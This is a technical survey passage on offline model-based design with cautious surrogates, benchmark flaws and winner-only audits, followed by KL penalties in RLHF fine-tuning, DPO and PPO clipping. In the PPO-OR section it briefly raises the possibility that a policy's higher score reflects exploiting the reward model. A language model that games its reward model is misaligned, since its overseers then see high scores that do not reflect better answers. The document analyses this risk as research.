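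| GFP | Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence of 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.927 | 0.945 |
| UTR | DNA sequence of 50 letters | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.699 |

COMs had the highest average, 0.985, and the ensemble average came next with 0.852. Nearly all the difference comes from Ant and Hopper. COMs were also the only method to beat the best record on every task.

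A Hopper design consists of the 5,126 weights of a small neural network that controls the robot, and the dataset has only 3,200 records. CbAS scored 0.141 on this task, far below the best record. Trabucco and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of modelling the whole space of valid designs, something COMs do not attempt.

COMs' lead almost disappears without Hopper. Over the other six tasks, COMs average 0.807, MINs (which train a generative model to produce designs for a requested value) average 0.800, CbAS averages 0.793, and the ensemble averages 0.730.

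COMs scored lower than plain gradient ascent on Superconductor and TF Bind 8. On TF Bind 8, this may be because any eight-letter sequence is fairly similar to at least one in the dataset. An ordinary surrogate would then be unlikely to make large errors, and a penalty would mostly rule out good sequences.

The scores also depend on being able to test many designs. On Hopper, the best of the 128 designs scored 2.056, but the median scored 0.375, well below the best existing design. The median was also below the best existing design on Ant and Superconductor. Trabucco and colleagues found that testing 55 designs was enough to get close to the Hopper score from all 128, but a team that could build only one or two might do worse than if it reused its best existing design.

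### Flaws in the tasks

Later researchers found that the scores in the Hopper dataset do not match the task evaluator's scores for the same designs. The evaluator, which should return a design's true score, simulates the robot once for up to 1,000 time steps, according to *Design-Bench* (2022). *ROMO* (2023) traces the error to the dataset's scoring function, which was meant for rescaled designs but was applied to designs that had not been rescaled. After relabelling the data, its researchers found that most records had low scores.

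Several papers dropped the task instead, including *ExPT* (2023) and *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024). All the methods in a comparison learn from the same faulty records, so the error does not prove that COMs' lead on Hopper was false. But a score of 2.056 has no clear meaning if the records that define a score of 1 are wrong. If the simulated result also varies from run to run, taking the best of 128 single runs adds another optimizer's curse.

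For three other tasks, Superconductor, GFP and UTR, a surrogate fitted to the full dataset stands in for the true objective in the test, because nobody can synthesise each proposed superconductor or protein. *ExPT* reports only a weak correlation between the Superconductor model's scores and the recorded values. For UTR, Trabucco and colleagues replaced the measured values with the model's predictions because the two disagreed. GFP hardly separates the methods, since eight of the ten scored either 0.864 or 0.865.

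The remaining tasks are Ant, D'Kitty and TF Bind 8. The first two use simulations, and TF Bind 8 looks up each sequence in a complete table of measurements. On these three, COMs average 0.946, MINs 0.922, CbAS 0.899, the ensemble 0.774 and plain gradient ascent 0.714. Only CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, averages higher, at 0.965, but its Ant score had a standard deviation of 0.74 between runs, compared with 0.016 for COMs. COMs therefore beat plain gradient ascent even without the flawed tasks, though most of the remaining advantage comes from Ant.

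### COMs among later methods

In more recent comparisons, COMs rank near the middle or below. Dao and colleagues compared 22 methods on Ant, D'Kitty, TF Bind 8 and TF Bind 10, which uses DNA sequences of ten letters. COMs' average rank was 13.25, slightly worse than plain gradient ascent's 12.75. ROOT had the best average rank, 1.25.

Ranks don't show the size of the differences, however. COMs beat plain gradient ascent by a wide margin on Ant (0.882 to 0.293) and a smaller one on D'Kitty (0.932 to 0.860). They lost narrowly on TF Bind 8 (0.940 to 0.985) and TF Bind 10 (0.621 to 0.638). COMs averaged 0.844 and gradient ascent 0.694. A team that mainly wants to avoid a very bad result could reasonably prefer COMs despite their lower rank.

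Dao and colleagues also trained some of the methods on only the lowest-scoring records, so that a search had to go further from the data to succeed.

| Task | Records kept | Plain gradient ascent | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | Poorest 50% | 0.580 | 0.935 |
| TF Bind 8 | Poorest 10% | 0.559 | 0.771 |
| Ant | Poorest 50% | 0.394 | 0.898 |
| Ant | Poorest 10% | 0.619 | 0.845 |

The penalty now helps on TF Bind 8 as well. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method without a pessimistic surrogate, can also do well with poor records. It scored 0.913 on TF Bind 8 with the poorest tenth, but only 0.281 on Ant.

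With even less data, the advantage became less consistent. Fadhel and colleagues kept only the poorest 1 per cent of the records and compared ten methods on six tasks. COMs ranked 6.08 on average, behind plain gradient ascent at 5.17. COMs scored higher than gradient ascent on Ant (0.908 to 0.734) but lower on D'Kitty (0.705 to 0.831), TF Bind 8 (0.438 to 0.782) and all three RNA design tasks. They had also trailed gradient ascent by at least 0.29 on each RNA task in Dao and colleagues' tests, so their weakness there is not confined to tiny datasets.

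The search may have barely moved on TF Bind 8. COMs scored 0.438 in all four runs, almost exactly the score of the best design in the standard dataset, from which Fadhel and colleagues took the starting designs. An excessive penalty could cause this, but Match-Opt, which trains its surrogate to match slopes and has no such penalty, also scored 0.438, so the small dataset may be responsible instead. Trabucco and colleagues had warned that surrogates like theirs can overfit when data are limited. The penalty lowers predictions at designs reached by climbing the surrogate, but it can't provide a useful search direction if the data don't contain one.

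Fadhel and colleagues fit slopes instead of values because adding a constant to every prediction leaves the best design unchanged. Other researchers train surrogates to rank designs correctly.

### Other ways to make a surrogate pessimistic

A team can train several networks on the same records and use the lowest of their predictions for each design. This lowers the surrogate's predictions only where the networks disagree. In tests by Trabucco and colleagues, using the lowest prediction gave an average score of 0.829 over the seven tasks, compared with 0.852 for using the mean prediction and 0.750 for a single network. Most of the benefit over a single network therefore came from combining networks, and taking the lowest prediction added nothing on average.

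Taking the minimum over the networks protects the search only if their disagreement grows as fast as the error. In the running example, if every network learns the line 2s, the lowest prediction is also 2s and the search never stops. If the networks learn lines with slopes of 1.8, 2 and 2.2, the search still never stops, because the lowest line rises forever. But if they learn 2s − cs², 2s and 2s + cs², their disagreement grows with the square of the distance. The lowest prediction is then 2s − cs², which is the same as using the distance penalty with λ = c.

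RoMA, another method from 2021, trains the surrogate to be smooth, so that a small change to a design can't cause a sudden jump in the prediction. This removes narrow false peaks, but it would not help in the running example, where the surrogate is a straight line and therefore already smooth. Trabucco and colleagues add that smoothing may not work when the true objective isn't smooth. In Dao and colleagues' comparison, RoMA had an average rank of 20 out of 22. It beat plain gradient ascent on Ant but did worse on the other three tasks.

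NEMO, which Fu and Levine introduced in 2021, uses normalised maximum likelihood. It divides the possible values of the objective into bins. It then places a candidate design's value in each bin in turn, measures how well a model can fit the records with that value included, and converts the results into probabilities.

Suppose the possible values are 0, 1 and 2. For a design near a good record, models retrained on each assumed value might give that value probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Dividing by their sum of 1.2 gives an expected value of about 1.67. Far from the records, no data contradict any of the assumed values, so all three probabilities might be 0.9. The expected value is then 1, even if an ordinary surrogate would extrapolate to 2. This pulls unsupported predictions towards the middle of the range, but a middling prediction may still look attractive if most records are poor.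 The method also requires training several models, whereas COMs train one. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* left NEMO out of its comparison because there was no open-source implementation.

A Gaussian process is pessimistic in a similar way without any special training, because its predictions return to the average away from the data. Dao and colleagues tested plain gradient ascent on the mean of a Gaussian process, and its average rank was 9.25, better than that of COMs. It scored higher than COMs on Ant, D'Kitty and TF Bind 10 but much lower on TF Bind 8 (0.770 against 0.940).

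## Choosing and auditing the amount of caution when true evaluations are scarce

All the offline methods above require someone to choose how cautious to be by setting a distance threshold, a penalty weight or a number of search steps. The best choice depends on how wrong the surrogate is where there are no data. In the running example, the surrogate predicts a gain of 2s. If the recorded designs all lie very close to s = 0, each of the following possible true curves fits them about equally well.

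| True gain | Best move | Gain at the best move | Gain after a move of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s − 0.5s² | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2s − s² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2s − 2s² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The team could find the right distance by measuring a few designs further out, but then the search would no longer be offline. Researchers who compare methods on a benchmark such as *Design-Bench* can score any design. Lyu and colleagues, for example, ran each competing method with the optimised settings from its original paper. Good benchmark scores may therefore depend partly on settings that a team with only a fixed dataset could not have found.

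### Substitutes for tuning on the true objective

The simplest substitute is a single default for every problem, such as the gap limit of 0.5 that COMs use for all continuous tasks. But the same setting can give different amounts of protection. Ma and Zhao trained surrogates to predict the 20th percentile of a design's value, so that the true value should usually be higher than the prediction. They fitted two surrogates with identical settings on a classifier-tuning task. When used to pick the best of 100 candidates, one overpredicted by more than the permitted tolerance in 30 per cent of trials, while the other performed safely.

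A team can also hide its best records, train the surrogate on the rest, and choose the amount of caution that works best on the hidden designs. This imitates the real task, where the search must go beyond the best known design. Suppose the best record in the running example is at s = 0.5, with a measured gain of 0.75, and a surrogate trained without it predicts a gain of 1. A penalty of λs² removes this overestimate of 0.25 when λ = 1, which is also the ideal value for the real search.

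This works because the over-prediction is s² at every distance. If the true gain were 2s − s⁴, the over-prediction at the hidden record would be only 0.0625, and the matching penalty would be λ = 0.25. The search would then move to s = 4, where the true gain is −248. Hiding the best records also gives the surrogate less information, so the right amount of caution may change when the team retrains it on the full dataset.

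Benchmark designers already remove top records to make tasks harder. *SOO-Bench* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes an adjustable percentage of the best designs for this reason, and an adjustable percentage of the worst to make the data sparser. Such tests compare methods on poor data, but they do not show whether settings chosen by testing on hidden records would suit the real search.

Another option is to stop the search when the surrogate shows a warning sign. Ma and Zhao tested four possible signs on 120 surrogates, none of which required measurements beyond the training data. Two were distances from the training data to the surrogate's ten highest-ranked candidates. The others were the spread of the top ten predictions and the amount by which the highest prediction exceeded the best training value. They called a surrogate malign if it over-predicted its chosen candidate by more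 than the tolerance in over half of its selections from pools of 1,000.

For linear surrogates, the excess over the best training value was larger for a malign surrogate than for a safe one in 99.6 per cent of pairs, and the two distances were larger in 97 and 93 per cent. For surrogates made of decision trees, none of the four signs exceeded 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Only 7 of the 60 tree surrogates were malign, so those figures are rough. A rule based on these signs might catch malign linear surrogates but could miss the errors of a different kind of model. Somebody would also still have to choose the threshold.

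Qian and colleagues argue that a method should perform well throughout the search, because nobody knows in advance when to stop. Their optimality indicator is the average true value over the search steps divided by the value of the best recorded design. Their stability indicator divides the same average by the highest true value found during the search. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals the average true value divided by the midpoint between the best recorded value and the highest value found.

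To apply this to the running example, we assume that the original design has a value of 1, so the value at s is 1 + 2s − s², and that the search takes four steps.

| Step size | True values along the search | Optimality | Stability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.44, 1.75, 1.94, 2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.75, 2, 1.75, 1 | 1.63 | 0.81 | 1.08 |
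| 0.75 | 1.94, 1.75, 0.44, −2 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Step sizes of 0.25 and 0.5 both reach the best design, but the search with larger steps then goes past it and gets a lower score. But this result depends on the number of steps. If the search with steps of 0.25 continued for four more steps, it would return to a value of 1 and its score would fall to 1.10. Calculating the score also requires the true value at every step, so it can help researchers compare methods on a benchmark, but a team can't use it to choose a step size for a new problem.

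### Why held-out error is a poor guide

The usual check on a surrogate is its average error on held-out records. As the constructions at the start showed, a surrogate with a nearly perfect R² can still rank the worst design highest. It can also rank designs correctly despite a poor R². If two designs have true values of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 3, its R² is −7, but the better design still gets the higher prediction.

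A surrogate's choice depends on the order of its predictions. Ma and Zhao prove that the choice is within ε of the best design in every pool if and only if the surrogate always predicts a higher value for the better of two designs whose true values differ by more than ε. If the surrogate fails on some pair, its choice from a pool of just those two designs can be more than ε below the best. If it never fails, it cannot choose a design more than ε worse than the best in the pool, because the best design would have a higher prediction.

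A small average error guarantees the right order only if it is small compared with the differences between designs. The surrogate can reverse two designs whose true values differ by γ only if it is wrong by at least γ/2 on one of them. Lyu and colleagues use this to show that the probability of ranking a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one is at most 4/γ² times the sum of the surrogate's mean squared errors on the two groups of designs. With γ = 0.1, the multiplier is 400, so the bound is uninformative unless the two errors add up to less than 0.0025.

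In March 2026, Lyu and colleagues argued for training surrogates to rank designs instead. They show that the guarantee for a ranking surrogate is tighter than the one for a surrogate trained on squared error when γ is small, the ranking surrogate orders its training pairs well, and those pairs are not too different from pairs that include nearly optimal designs. The analysis assumes that the loss on each pair lies between 0 and 1 and that the search finds the surrogate's maximum.

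This compares two upper bounds, so it does not prove that a ranking surrogate always chooses better designs. The bounds also treat extrapolation differently, since the ranking bound includes the mismatch term described at the start and the squared-error bound, as stated, does not.

If the ranking loss also changes at a limited rate as the designs change, the mismatch term grows with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the data. Lyu and colleagues tested this on the Branin function, a two-variable problem with three equally good optima, after removing the best 40 per cent of the designs. A surrogate trained mostly by comparing high-scoring records with lower-scoring ones recovered all three peaks, while one trained on squared error flattened them. Both surrogates, and the earlier method from *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, still put a larger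 proportion of pairs in the wrong order farther from the data.

On five Design-Bench tasks, the new method had an average rank of 1.6 among seven methods, followed by the earlier ranking method at 2.6. But a ranking surrogate still needs a stopping point. Lyu and colleagues rescale its predictions to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 so that they can reuse the standard step size and number of steps. In the running example, if the records all lie between s = 0 and s = 0.5, the surrogate 2s orders them correctly. It would get a perfect score on a ranking test with held-out records, even though the true order reverses after s = 1.

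### Accuracy along the search path

Gradient descent on a convex function can succeed with a surrogate that is accurate only along the search path. In a September 2026 paper, Qian and colleagues (not the group behind SOO-Bench) prove similar results for searches that compare predicted values. These results require the surrogate's relative error to be at most β at every design the search evaluates.

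Suppose a team is choosing 10 of 100 possible sensor sites to cover as much ground as possible. A greedy search adds one site at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. With exact values, the result covers at least 65 per cent as much ground as the best possible choice. Qian and colleagues' formula lowers this guarantee to 59 per cent when β is 1 per cent and to 30 per cent when β is 10 per cent. The surrogate has to be accurate only for the 955 sets that the search evaluates, out of trillions of possible sets.

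The guarantee relies on coverage having diminishing returns, meaning that a site adds less when more sites are already in place, and on additional sites never reducing the total. When adding an item can reduce the total, the guarantee for a local search that adds and removes items starts at a third and falls to about 14 per cent with 100 items and an error of 1 per cent.

Qian and colleagues developed a method that learns from plausible search paths through the records. Its average rank of 3.1 was the best of 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. But the search path depends on the surrogate's own predictions, so checking the surrogate where it has to be accurate requires new measurements.

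### Measuring only the winners

Ma and Zhao's August 2026 preprint proposes a small audit of this kind. The team draws a fresh pool of candidates and measures only the one the surrogate ranks first. It repeats this with new pools and counts how often the surrogate over-predicts the top candidate's value by more than a chosen tolerance.

Measuring randomly chosen candidates instead can miss the errors that matter. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 candidates in the running example lie between s = 0 and s = 0.25, and the other one lies near s = 3. The surrogate over-predicts the distant candidate by about 9, but its errors on the rest are within a tolerance of 1. A random sample of 100 candidates has a 90 per cent chance of containing no distant ones. But a pool of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and the surrogate always ranks it highest, so the team would expect to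 find a serious error within the first two winners.

If the surrogate over-predicts a fraction p of candidates by more than the tolerance, the probability that the winner of N is one of them is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is no more than Np. For example, if p is at most 1 in 10,000, the true value of the winner of 1,000 is at least the prediction minus the tolerance with probability at least 0.9. This guarantee covers only over-prediction, so a much better candidate may have lost because the surrogate under-predicted it.

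Showing with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random measurements, even if none of them reveals an error. Measuring winners tests the 10 per cent failure limit directly, and 29 winners without a failure are enough for the same confidence. For a failure limit of 1 per cent, about 300 are needed.

A team could choose the amount of caution by running the same test on several settings and keeping the least cautious one that passes. But testing more settings makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. With ten settings, each needs 51 clean results instead of 29 to keep 95 per cent confidence overall, or 510 measurements in total. The team also has to compare the measured values of the winners, because a surrogate that always recommends a mediocre known design would pass easily.

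Another version of the audit sets a floor that most future winners should meet. The team measures the winners of 120 pools and uses the twelfth-lowest value as the floor. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 20 per cent of later winners will fall below it. This guarantee holds for any surrogate, but a poor surrogate will have a low floor. If the measurements have a noise level of σ, the team can lower the floor by about 2.4σ and raise the 20 per cent limit to 25 per cent.

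Ma and Zhao compared this floor with one calibrated on 120 randomly chosen candidates. The random calibration aimed for a 20 per cent failure rate and came close on ordinary candidates, but up to 99 per cent of winners fell below its floor. With the winner audit, the failure rate was between 4 and 15 per cent in all 16 comparisons. For the same reason, simulating the selected wings was a more relevant test of the glider-wing study's intervals than measuring their coverage of held-back examples.

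Showing that the winner is nearly the best in its pool takes far more measurements. With pools of 100 and a failure limit of 10 per cent, this version of the audit needs at least 5,990. Ma and Zhao prove that, for any audit that gives this guarantee for every problem, the number of measurements must grow at least as fast as the pool size divided by the failure limit.

### How well the audit predicted good choices

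Ma and Zhao tested the approach on three tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate. Two involved choosing settings for machine-learning models, with 1,152 candidates for gradient-boosted trees and 576 for a support-vector classifier. The third used NAS-Bench-201, a published table of the accuracy of 15,625 neural network designs.

They fitted 432 surrogates of six types, trained on records from either all the candidates or only the poorer half. For each surrogate, they calculated the average loss in true value from using its choice from a pool of 100 candidates instead of the best one in the pool. They compared this loss with R² and with a version of the audit that measures two candidates per round, the winner of a pool and one new random candidate. The audit counts how often the random candidate is better by more than the tolerance. The table gives each measure's rank correlation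 with the loss, where 1 would mean it ordered the surrogates perfectly.

| Task | Training records | Audit with 120 rounds | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | All candidates | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees | Poorer half | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector classifier | All candidates | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector classifier | Poorer half | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | All candidates | 0.90 | 0.38 |
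| NAS-Bench-201 | Poorer half | 0.80 | 0.33 |

With thousands of rounds, the audit's correlations rose to between 0.89 and 0.99. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that this is partly because the audit closely resembles the selection it is meant to predict. The more useful finding is that R² was a fair guide on the two small tuning tasks but a poor one on NAS-Bench-201. The value of R² does not show whether it is a good guide on a given task.

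The rate of errors among random candidates was also a poor guide to whether a surrogate was safe to select with. Two linear surrogates for the classifier task over-predicted 24.7 and 25.2 per cent of random candidates by more than the tolerance. When each was used to select from pools of 1,000, one never over-predicted its top-ranked candidate by that much and the other always did. Random forests could over-predict a third of the candidates and still be safe to select with, because the candidates they over-predicted were seldom at the top of the ranking.

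Even the shorter audit needs 240 measurements for its 120 rounds, which is a lot for a small problem. Ma and Zhao used only 40 to 160 records to train each surrogate on the two tuning tasks. For the classifier, 240 measurements would cover over 40 per cent of all the candidates. A team that could make that many measurements might do better to use them for Bayesian optimisation.

The audit makes more sense when a team will use the same surrogate many times. On NAS-Bench-201, Ma and Zhao looked for designs in the top 1 per cent, which a random search finds once in every 100 measurements. When a surrogate chose the best design from each pool of 100, about one choice in four was in the top 1 per cent, so each success took about 4 measurements, a 25-fold saving. That excludes 200 measurements for training and 120 for an audit that uses one per round. Including them reduces the saving to 14-fold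 for a campaign that finds 100 designs and 6-fold for one that finds 25. The saving would be smaller against a better search method than random search.

These results come from one preprint, which Ma and Zhao published without their experiment code. All three tasks involve choosing machine-learning models from a finite list, and the main comparisons have no measurement noise. None involves a physical design or a surrogate that the optimiser climbs step by step. In principle, a team could audit a gradient search by repeating it from random starting points and measuring the endpoints, as long as the team later used the search in the same way.

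### When an audit stops being valid

An audit applies to one fitted surrogate, one true objective and one source of candidates. Ma and Zhao changed the source on NAS-Bench-201 by adding weak designs to the pools. Once the added designs had shifted about 20 per cent of the probability, some surrogates' winners fell below the old floor more often than the permitted 20 per cent of the time. With a 39 per cent shift, the worst failure rate was 27 per cent. New audits restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. In a separate test, Ma and Zhao changed the objective to accuracy on different image datasets, and all 24 new audits held.

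A new audit has to use true evaluations. Suppose a surrogate ranks the worse of two designs higher, and the team treats the surrogate's repeated predictions as independent measurements. The predictions agree every time, so the team grows more confident and eventually certifies the worse design without having measured either one.

Retraining the surrogate also invalidates an audit, because surrogates trained with the same recipe can behave very differently. Measured winners are valuable training data because they show where the surrogate is too optimistic, but a surrogate retrained on them needs a new audit.

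The improvement can still be worth the extra measurements. In a simulated test, Ma and Zhao raised some of a perfect surrogate's predictions until it failed the stricter audit for nearly optimal choices. Replacing the highest predictions with true values made the failing surrogates pass again after 50 to 530 corrections, whereas correcting 6,400 randomly chosen predictions fixed none of them.

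## Fine-tuning: how a KL penalty sets the distance from a reference model

Fine-tuning a language model produces answers much faster than people can judge them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used two million sampled answers in each main training run and at most 60,000 human labels. A reward model therefore has to score the answers, and a penalty on KL divergence limits how far the language model can move from the reference model to increase its score.

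### From human preferences to a reward

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The policy is the model in training. It starts as a copy of the reference model, which stays frozen and has usually learned from examples of good answers.

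1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the reference model, and ask people which they prefer.
2. Train a reward model to give higher scores to the preferred answers.
3. Train the policy to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model.

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four answers, but many teams ask them to choose between two. For two answers with scores r₁ and r₂, the usual Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂). If the first answer scores 1 higher, that probability is 73 per cent. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the reference model's answers had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

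The human judgements are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues chose among four answers, they agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers 38 per cent of the time on how positive a text was and 46 per cent of the time on summaries. Random guessing would give 25 per cent agreement.

### The penalised objective and its solution

For a given prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

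E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is an answer from the policy, r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers, and β is its price. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and it keeps the answers varied. It also kept their story continuations coherent, since they had asked labellers to judge only the style.

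The best policy has a simple form. Multiply each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), then divide by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice.

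Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50 per cent, and one scores 1 higher than the other. With β = 1, fine-tuning raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 per cent. With β = 0.5 it rises to 88 per cent, and with β = 0.1 to 99.995 per cent. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. Fine-tuning weights the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β), just as CbAS, the protein-design method, weights a prior by the predicted chance of success.

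A small KL coefficient β makes the reference model's probabilities easy to override. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.03 for one summarisation task, so a score difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 300 trillion. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β = 0.001, where the same difference multiplies the odds by e^1000. These figures describe the ideal policy, which a real training run may never reach.

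In the running example, each answer is a number s. The reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is 2s and the true quality is 2s − s². Multiplying the reference density, which is proportional to e^(−s²/2), by e^(2s/β) gives a normal distribution with mean m = 2/β and the same standard deviation. Its KL divergence from the reference is m²/2. The spread lowers the average quality of both models equally, so the gain in average true quality over the reference is 2m − m².

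| β | Mean of tuned policy | KL divergence | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | −3 |

The penalty is βm²/2, which equals the earlier distance penalty λm² with λ = β/2, so the gains match those for λ = 4, 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

The solution also makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the score of an answer and fits the policy directly to the recorded preferences. The unknown Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. If people prefer the first answer 73 per cent of the time, the scores should differ by 1. With β = 0.1, the policy's odds of giving the first answer over the second should then be e^10, or about 22,000,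 times the reference model's.

DPO trains on a fixed dataset without sampling from the policy. How far the policy moves from the reference model depends on disagreement in the data as well as on β. If every label for a pair favours the same answer, fitting the labels pushes the odds of that answer over the other towards infinity at any β. When a dataset has only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, so the distance depends partly on when training stops and on how changes for one pair affect the others.

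### Estimating and clipping the penalty

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so training estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers. The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. *OR ELSE* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the last token receives the reward model's score and every token's reward is reduced by β times its log-ratio. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the log-ratio is log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.05, the deduction is about 0.07. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model receives a bonus instead, so the estimate for one answer can be negative even though the true divergence cannot.

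Where the penalty enters the calculation matters. For some of their runs, Rane and colleagues added the average log-ratio directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the rewards. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they disappear from the gradient, and the term lowers the probability of every sampled token, even those the policy already produces less often than the reference model would. On average this has no effect at the first step on a batch, because the probabilities must sum to 1. At later steps on the same batch, it pushes the policy away from the version that wrote the answers, not towards the reference model.

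A few answers can have extreme log-ratios, which makes the estimate unstable, so some implementations clip each log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the score that a team calculates for a policy and its true penalised value. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

(1 + 2βτ)a + C√L + β E[excess]

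with probability 1 − δ. In the first term, a = √(ln(4/δ)/2n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2nK) measures the sampling error from using n prompts and K answers per prompt. In the last, the excess is the amount by which the size of an answer's log-ratio exceeds τ. More samples reduce the first term but not the last, because clipping changes the quantity being estimated.

Raising the clipping threshold reduces the estimate's bias but makes it noisier. The bound is smallest when clipping affects a fraction 2a of the answers. With four answers per prompt and 95 per cent confidence, this fraction is 14 per cent for 1,000 prompts and 1.4 per cent for 100,000.

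This rule applies to a fixed policy, but training can change the policy in response to the clipping. Clipping caps the penalty on any answer at βτ, while the reward in the running example rises without limit. With β = 2 and τ = 5, the penalised score is 1 at m = 1 and at least 12 − 10 = 2 at m = 6. The clipped objective therefore gives a higher score to the policy at m = 6, whose true gain is −24. Training that moves gradually might still stop near m = 1, because the score falls before it rises again.

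The middle term in the bound covers the reward model's error. L is the model's mean squared error on answers like those it was trained on, and C grows as the policy moves away from those answers. In the running example, C is e raised to the KL divergence, so C is 1.6 at β = 2 and 7.4 at β = 1. Tang and colleagues note that a team usually cannot observe L, because preference labels do not give the true reward.

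### Limits on one update and on the total distance

Reinforcement learning methods also limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch of answers. They do this because training reuses each batch for several steps, and its estimates of which tokens helped become unreliable as the policy changes. The penalty on divergence from the frozen reference model protects instead against errors in the reward model.

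Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) sets a maximum KL divergence for each update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) clips its objective instead. If a token turned out better than expected, the objective gives no further credit once the token's probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20 per cent, and if it turned out worse, the credit for lowering its probability stops after an equal proportional fall.

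Neither method limits the total distance from the reference model. In the running example, suppose each update moves the mean by 0.1, so its KL divergence from the previous version is only 0.005. Thirty updates take the mean to 3. Their divergences add up to 0.15, but the divergence from the reference model is 4.5, because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between the means. Likewise, PPO can raise a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.24 on one batch, to 0.288 on the next, and to 0.86 after eight batches.

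PPO's clipping does not strictly limit a single update either. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability past a boundary, but changes made for other tokens can still carry it past, and clipping does not pull it back. Rane and colleagues tested a smoother alternative, PPO-OR. For a token that should become more likely, the loss is the squared shortfall of its log-ratio below a margin of 0.2, and zero beyond it. The gradient therefore shrinks gradually to zero as the log-ratio approaches the margin, rather than cutting off abruptly as it does with ordinary clipping.

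In the PPO-OR experiments, a model with one billion parameters was trained three times with each method. PPO-OR reached an average reward-model score of 0.500, compared with 0.195 for ordinary PPO. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final score, and it ordered only 60 to 61 per cent of its own training pairs correctly. Without human judgements of the answers, we can't tell whether the higher score reflects better answers or more exploitation of the surrogate.

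Late in training, the log-ratio between the current model and the version that wrote the batch averaged 0.3 to 0.5 per token in absolute value under both methods. Ordinary clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once the log-ratio reaches about 0.18 for increases or 0.22 for decreases, so the average token had moved well past the boundary.

In runs with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares answers to the same prompt with one another, the figure was between 5 and 13, with or without the new loss. A log-ratio of 5 means a 148-fold change in probability. These were the runs with the penalty added directly to the loss, which may partly explain the figure. With the new loss, once a discouraged token passes its margin, the main loss stops acting on it, but the misplaced penalty keeps lowering its probability. Rane and colleagues list the penalty's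 placement among several possible causes that they did not separate. They did not measure the total distance from the frozen reference model in any run.

Some teams drop the reference penalty and rely on clipping alone. When Jia and colleagues did this with GRPO on mathematics problems, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose only from 59.87 to 60.27 per cent. However, the reward in that setting depends on whether the final answer is correct, so it is much harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. The penalty may also have been too weak to matter. At β = 0.001, one of the values in their controlled tests, even a divergence of 100 reduces the reward for a correct answer by only a tenth.

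### How teams set the distance

With a fixed β, the distance depends on the scale of the rewards, as with any penalty, and also on chance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each update:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2;

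new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e).

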